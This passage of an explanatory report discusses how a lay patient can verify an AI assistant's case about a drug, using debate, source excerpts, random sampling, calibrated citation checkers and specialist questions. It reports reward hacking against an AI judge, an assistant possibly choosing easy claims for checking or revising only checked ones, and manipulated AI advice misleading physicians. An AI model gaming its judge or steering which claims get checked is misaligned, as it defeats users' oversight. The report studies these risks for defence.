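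Experiments have only begun. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their study as the first full test of this kind of debate with language models, and report misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports more encouraging results for debate in general. When an AI judge scored a single model's answers to mathematics problems, the model's scores kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. Training two models to argue against each other reduced the problem.

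The patient can't train a pair of AI systems, but she can ask a second assistant how likely each essential claim is, and then how likely the conclusion is. If it gives every claim 95% and the conclusion 10%, its estimates conflict with the argument, even if it can't identify the bad step. No theorem guarantees that the estimates are reliable, but a gap that large gives her reason to ask about it.

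### Treating each inference as another claim

The debaters in the physics experiments sometimes made only true claims that together gave a false impression. Barnes and Christiano responded by also letting the opponent dispute which answer was better given the claims made so far. The patient could do something similar by writing down each inference as a separate claim and asking the assistant to defend it.

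This would put B on her list when she might otherwise have overlooked it. The assistant would have to explain why results in people over 70 apply to a patient of 50, and she could check any source it gave. She can also judge some inferences herself, such as the assistant's step from an unclear risk ratio to "D does not reduce deaths".

The objection is that most inferences aren't like that. Whether B is true depends on how D works and on what else people over 70 die of, and the patient lacks that kind of knowledge. Dey and Collomosse didn't ask members of the public to judge whether combined evidence supported a claim, because they considered it a task for experts and expected the answers to add more noise than information. They didn't test this, so their view is an informed opinion rather than a finding.

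Writing the inferences down may not settle the dispute either. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is too. The tortoise accepts this as well, but asks why the conclusion follows from all three. At some point a reader has to recognise that a step is good, and an expert may recognise good steps that a layperson can't.

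Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of many answers that they couldn't support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument a layperson could verify. If they are right, demanding explicit steps favours whichever side can produce them, and a chatbot can produce them on request.

The patient can therefore sometimes show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its claims, but she can seldom show that it does. Writing out the inferences still helps her decide what to ask. She began with 40 claims and didn't know which mattered. Now she can ask her doctor how well the results of a trial in people over 70 apply to someone who is 50, and the doctor can answer without reading the other claims.

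## How well non-experts can do the checking

The second premise of the argument for tracing is that a non-expert can check each claim. So far, this report has assumed that the patient opens every article and never gets tired. Researchers have measured what ordinary people do when they are given an AI system's answers and a way to check them.

### Full articles, excerpts and explanations

At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 162 members of the American public 15 AI-generated answers each about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. For example, one answer said that a study done in Scotland took place in Alberta.

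A third of the participants had the full article. Another third had only the three paragraphs that a simple search program picked as the best matches for the answer. The rest had only an AI system's explanation of the answer. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| What participants could consult | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Confidence |
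|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 91% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 84% | 4.2 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 40% | 98% | 4.2 |

The columns for wrong and right answers are calculated from overall accuracy and how often participants accepted an answer, assuming exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but that measure obscures the main result, which is how many errors people missed. Because 70% of the answers were right, someone who accepted all of them would score 70%. People with an AI explanation came close to accepting every answer. They missed more than half of the errors and felt as confident as everyone else.

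The researchers told the AI model to justify each answer, right or wrong, which gave its explanations an unfair influence. The explanations sometimes included objections anyway. The same model had also written the answers, although participants were told that "a different AI" was checking them. Explanations that argued both sides might have done less harm, but a patient who asks her AI assistant why a claim is right is asking for the same kind of justification the model was told to give.

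The paragraphs worked well for checking short answers, such as a location. For longer answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, though their lead over people with only the paragraphs could be due to chance. So the patient can use excerpts to check a number, but she should open the article to check what a trial found overall.

These results are encouraging for the second premise, since people with no special training caught about three quarters of the errors in under a minute each. But the material was easy, because the articles were written for the public and nobody needed to know what a risk ratio was. The participants also had no personal stake in the answers, so a patient worried about her own drug might take more care.

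### What experienced reviewers check

Researchers who review papers for conferences know their fields, but they don't check most citations either. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 12 reviewers and a survey of 203, all from artificial intelligence and the study of how people use computers. One reviewer said that perhaps three to five of a hundred citations in a paper were truly important. Others skipped citations when the surrounding argument seemed reasonable, or followed up only those that interested them.

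When asked what made checking difficult, 88% of those surveyed chose lack of time, 63% chose finding the exact statement in the source, 43% chose unfamiliarity with the field, and 40% chose not always having access to the paper. Only unfamiliarity with the field has much to do with expertise, and an assistant that quotes the passage removes much of the difficulty of finding it.

Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported. The respondents probably care more about citations than most reviewers do, so actual checking may be even rarer than they reported.

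Fang and colleagues also describe a case in which a simple check would have helped. A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. It has since been cited more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. Leung and colleagues found in 2017 that fewer than 20% of the citing works acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients. Anyone could have seen this restriction by reading the letter, even without a medical degree.

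### The case against doing your own research

Comparing a sentence with a page is a narrow task. Some of the patient's other checks, such as looking for trials the assistant left out, require her to search the web and decide what to believe, which can backfire.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles, some of them false. Searching online to evaluate a false article made people more likely to believe it, mainly among those whose searches returned low-quality sites. When a false story is new, reliable sources may not have written about it yet, and a search for its distinctive words mostly finds other sites that repeat it. The patient runs the same risk if she pastes the assistant's sentence about D into a search engine. She would do better to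 search for the trial's registration number, which will find the trial whatever its result.

The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Do Your Own Research!* (2022), argues that lay people who investigate a question that experts have settled are likely to end up knowing less. They may be misled by bad evidence, or by good evidence that they can't put in context. He still thinks lay research can improve their understanding, provided they explore the subject without expecting to confirm or refute the experts. *Do Your Own Research*, by Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), stresses that novices often can't tell how badly they are doing. Among the CSIRO participants, for example, the group that missed the most errors was no less confident.

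Levy's objection applies strongly to a patient who reads about D for a week and then stops taking it, but much less to one who finds that a cited article doesn't exist. The second patient hasn't tried to settle whether D works, and her finding gives her no reason to depart from the guidelines, which Levy wants her to follow. A patient whose checks all succeed is a harder case. She has learned that the assistant reported its sources accurately, but she may feel she has learned that it is right about D. Taking the assistant's argument to a doctor protects her from that mistake, as long as she is willing to hear that the argument is wrong.

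### Which claims to check, and how many

A patient with one free evening might check ten of the 40 claims at random. If three of the 40 are wrong, she has a 59% chance of picking at least one of them.

1 − (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.59

To have a 95% chance of finding an error, she would have to check 25 claims. The calculation also assumes that she recognises a bad claim when she reads its source. If she catches 74% of them, as the CSIRO participants with the full article did, her chance of finding an error with ten checks falls to about 47%.

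Checking a larger sample still leaves some doubt. Suppose a research agent produces a report with thousands of claims, and a reader checks 30 at random and finds no errors. If 10% of the claims were wrong, she would still find no errors in a sample of 30 about 4% of the time.

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

By the usual 5% standard, an error rate of nearly 10% is therefore still plausible, which would mean up to 200 errors in a report with 2,000 claims. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after *n* clean checks is about 3/*n*.

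Random checks can also easily miss an error that would overturn the conclusion. The case fails if the claim that the largest trial recorded its deaths accurately is false, but a random sample of ten claims has only a 25% chance of including it. The patient should therefore check every essential claim first. She can't infer much about the rest of the case from those results, because the assistant may have taken more care over the claims that mattered most. If she has time, she can then check a random sample of the other claims to estimate how careless the assistant was.

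She should draw that sample herself. If the assistant suggests ten claims to check, it could pick all ten from the 37 that are correct, and she would find no errors. An assistant asked for good examples will tend to offer claims with clear sources, which are the least likely to be wrong. Her own preferences are unreliable too, since the reviewers in the survey tended to skip whatever already seemed reasonable. Once the assistant has finished writing, she can number the claims and choose among them with a random number generator. Waiting until then prevents the assistant from revising only the claims she will check.

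### A guarantee for citation checkers

Software can check all 40 claims in minutes, but different programs give different answers. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers. The most lenient marked about 3% of citations as unsupported and the strictest up to 18%. But on claims that people had already labelled, the strictest recognised only 25% of the sound citations, so its higher count doesn't show that it was better at finding errors. In a closer comparison of three of the checkers, 60% to 80% of the citations that one flagged were acceptable to another.

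The researchers' remedy is to measure a checker's mistakes and set its threshold accordingly. The checker scores each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim. Suppose people have found 99 citations that are definitely unsupported. The researchers sort these citations' scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. The checker then flags every citation that scores at or below it.

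If a new unsupported citation resembles the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. The score is at or below the threshold in at least 90 of those positions, so the program catches the citation at least 90% of the time. In general, with *n* labelled examples and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the *k*th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

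*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The method works even with a mediocre checker, although a worse one will flag more citations that are sound. When Goo and colleagues tested the method on new examples of the same kind, the catch rate matched the target.

The guarantee depends on the citations being checked resembling the examples used to set the threshold. The unsupported examples paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper, which is easy to spot. In a real misreading, the passage is usually on the right topic. When the researchers applied the threshold to these harder cases, a program set to catch 90% of unsupported claims caught 37%. If six of the assistant's 30 citations were unsupported in this way, an average of 3.8 would get through instead of 0.6. Setting the threshold with harder examples can restore the guarantee, but then a person has to review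 more flagged citations.

The patient can't calibrate a checker for papers about D because she has no labelled examples. If a product is advertised as catching 90% of bad citations, she can at least ask what kinds it was tested on. When the researchers used their checker to judge whether the answer to a medical study's question was yes or no, it did hardly better than chance, because it tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

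The researchers also found that the rate of unsupported citations looks several times higher when a checker sees only the beginning of a source. If that happened in the tests by Onweller and colleagues, more of their models' citations were supported than reported.

### Errors planted in trial reports

AI systems can also look for faults in the papers themselves. In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The team repeated a 2008 experiment in which a journal sent 607 reviewers three trial reports with deliberate errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors in each report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

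According to the Polish news site Geekweek, the human reviewers found 27% of the planted errors, and the best of 15 AI models, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. The best result was 99% on 58 trials published in 2026, which the models were less likely to have memorised.

The comparison favours the models in several ways. Nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so they could stop once they had found one bad enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the gap "somewhat unfair" because a language model won't stop looking. The models also learned from guidelines on trial methods that weren't yet in common use in 2008. According to N + 1's *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки* (2026), two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews. The graders followed a fixed answer key, which limits bias,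 but both come from the company that made the winning model.

The improvement seems real. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and none found more than about 21%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report that the best score on their test of policy papers rose from around 30% to 99% in about 18 months.

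But strong results on one test don't carry over to every other. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one flaw in each of 200 articles from journals including *Nature* and *Science*. Four current models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. Part of the gap may be because clinical trials follow strict rules, and a departure from a rule is easier to notice than a flaw in an unusual experiment. If so, models are more likely to catch flaws in the evidence on the patient's question, which is about a drug.

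### False alarms

A checker that objects to everything will find every error. Hamroun also had the models review the original articles, all of which had passed peer review. One model recommended major revision or rejection for only 17.5% of the articles, but another did so for all of them, so the patient would learn nothing from a harsh verdict by the second model.

In Rust's experiment, the models reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted any. Some of those objections may have been correct, since good journals do publish flawed papers. The most common objection was that a conclusion went further than the results supported.

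Suppose a checker catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If three of the 40 claims in a case are false, it will flag, on average, about 2.9 of the false claims and 7.4 of the 37 true ones. The patient gets about ten warnings, of which about three are justified. She has to check all ten against the sources, but that is much less work than checking all 40 claims.

An audit of astrophysics in November 2026 shows what happens when people publish an AI's warnings without checking them. Its creators used Claude Opus 5.5 and announced 872 major errors in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that only 659 papers had been checked in detail, although the announcement mentioned 50,000, and that many of the supposed errors were the AI system's own. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few papers he knew. The first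 error listed was a claim that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and he found the AI system's proposed correction barely readable.

Torrey chose papers he was familiar with, so his findings don't establish what share of the 872 is wrong. But they show why a long list of errors shouldn't impress a lay reader. He needed years of training to dismiss the first item, and most readers of the announcement couldn't have done so.

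### When the checker makes the same mistake

Two AI systems may agree because they learned the same error from similar text. Suppose the patient thinks a claim from one assistant is 90% likely to be true and asks a second assistant, which accepts 95% of true claims. If the second assistant is independent of the first and accepts 20% of the first one's false claims, its approval raises the probability to about 98%. If it makes most of the same errors as the first and accepts 80% of those false claims, its approval raises the probability only to about 91%.

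AI models may also share preferences. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by well-paid experts with reviews by Claude. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5, used as a judge, chose Claude's review in every pair. Three former journal editors also usually preferred Claude's review, choosing it 87% of the time, but they saw only ten pairs.

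The patient can reduce the problem by using a model from another company and showing it only the claim and the source, not the first assistant's reasoning. She should ask it for the passage rather than a verdict, since the CSIRO participants caught twice as many errors with excerpts as with explanations. She can also test the model by changing "two years" to "three years" in one claim, making similar changes to four others, and counting how many of the five it flags. These errors are easy to spot, so a model that misses them is useless as a checker, but one that finds all five could still miss a subtle misreading.

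### Persuasion and debate

The assistant can also affect the patient's judgement directly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The assistant's argument may therefore convince her more through skill than through the strength of its evidence. As a precaution, she can check the list of claims before reading the full argument.

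Hearing a second AI argue the opposite side can help non-experts judge claims more accurately. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to one AI advisor or to two that argued opposite sides. Judgements were 4% to 10% more accurate with two advisors. People who already held mainstream views gained the most, up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims. Those who were sceptical of the mainstream view and had started out wrong improved by 4.7%.

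The correct answers in that study agreed with established science, so the study shows that debate can lead people towards a correct consensus, but not that it would help them notice a mistaken one. If the patient has a second assistant argue against the first, she should make both quote their sources so that she can check the points on which they disagree.

### Questions for a specialist

Non-experts still can't do some checks, however good their tools are, and a 2026 dispute among economists illustrates this limit. Anonymous auditors used AI tools to examine 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who study inequality. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". Pielke reports in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that the auditors counted 147 serious problems, of which they classed 53 as "major defects" and 94 as "major contested choices". By their own account, none of these overturned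 any paper's core result.

A lay reader might be able to confirm a defect such as a wrong formula, though here the auditors hadn't released their code or data. She would need an economist to decide whether a choice is reasonable, or whether an item belongs in the first group or the second.

Specialists can be misled as well. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a preprint in which 225 physicians received written cases along with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made harmful decisions 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when they didn't. Only two physicians noticed the manipulation. So it is better for the patient to send her doctor a specific question, with the source it depends on, than to just forward the assistant's case and ask whether it is right.

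| What the patient found | What she can ask |
|---|---|
| Two long trials give a risk ratio of 0.98, and all five trials give 0.86 | Is there a good medical reason to leave out the three shorter trials? |
| A third of the patients in the largest trial had stopped taking D | Could that hide a benefit for people who keep taking it? |
| The evidence of kidney damage is a small change in one blood test | Does a change of that size matter for someone with healthy kidneys? |

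Her doctor may be able to answer the third question straight away. She may have to take the first to someone who analyses trials for a living, but that person could answer it from the five trial reports alone, without seeing the assistant's argument.
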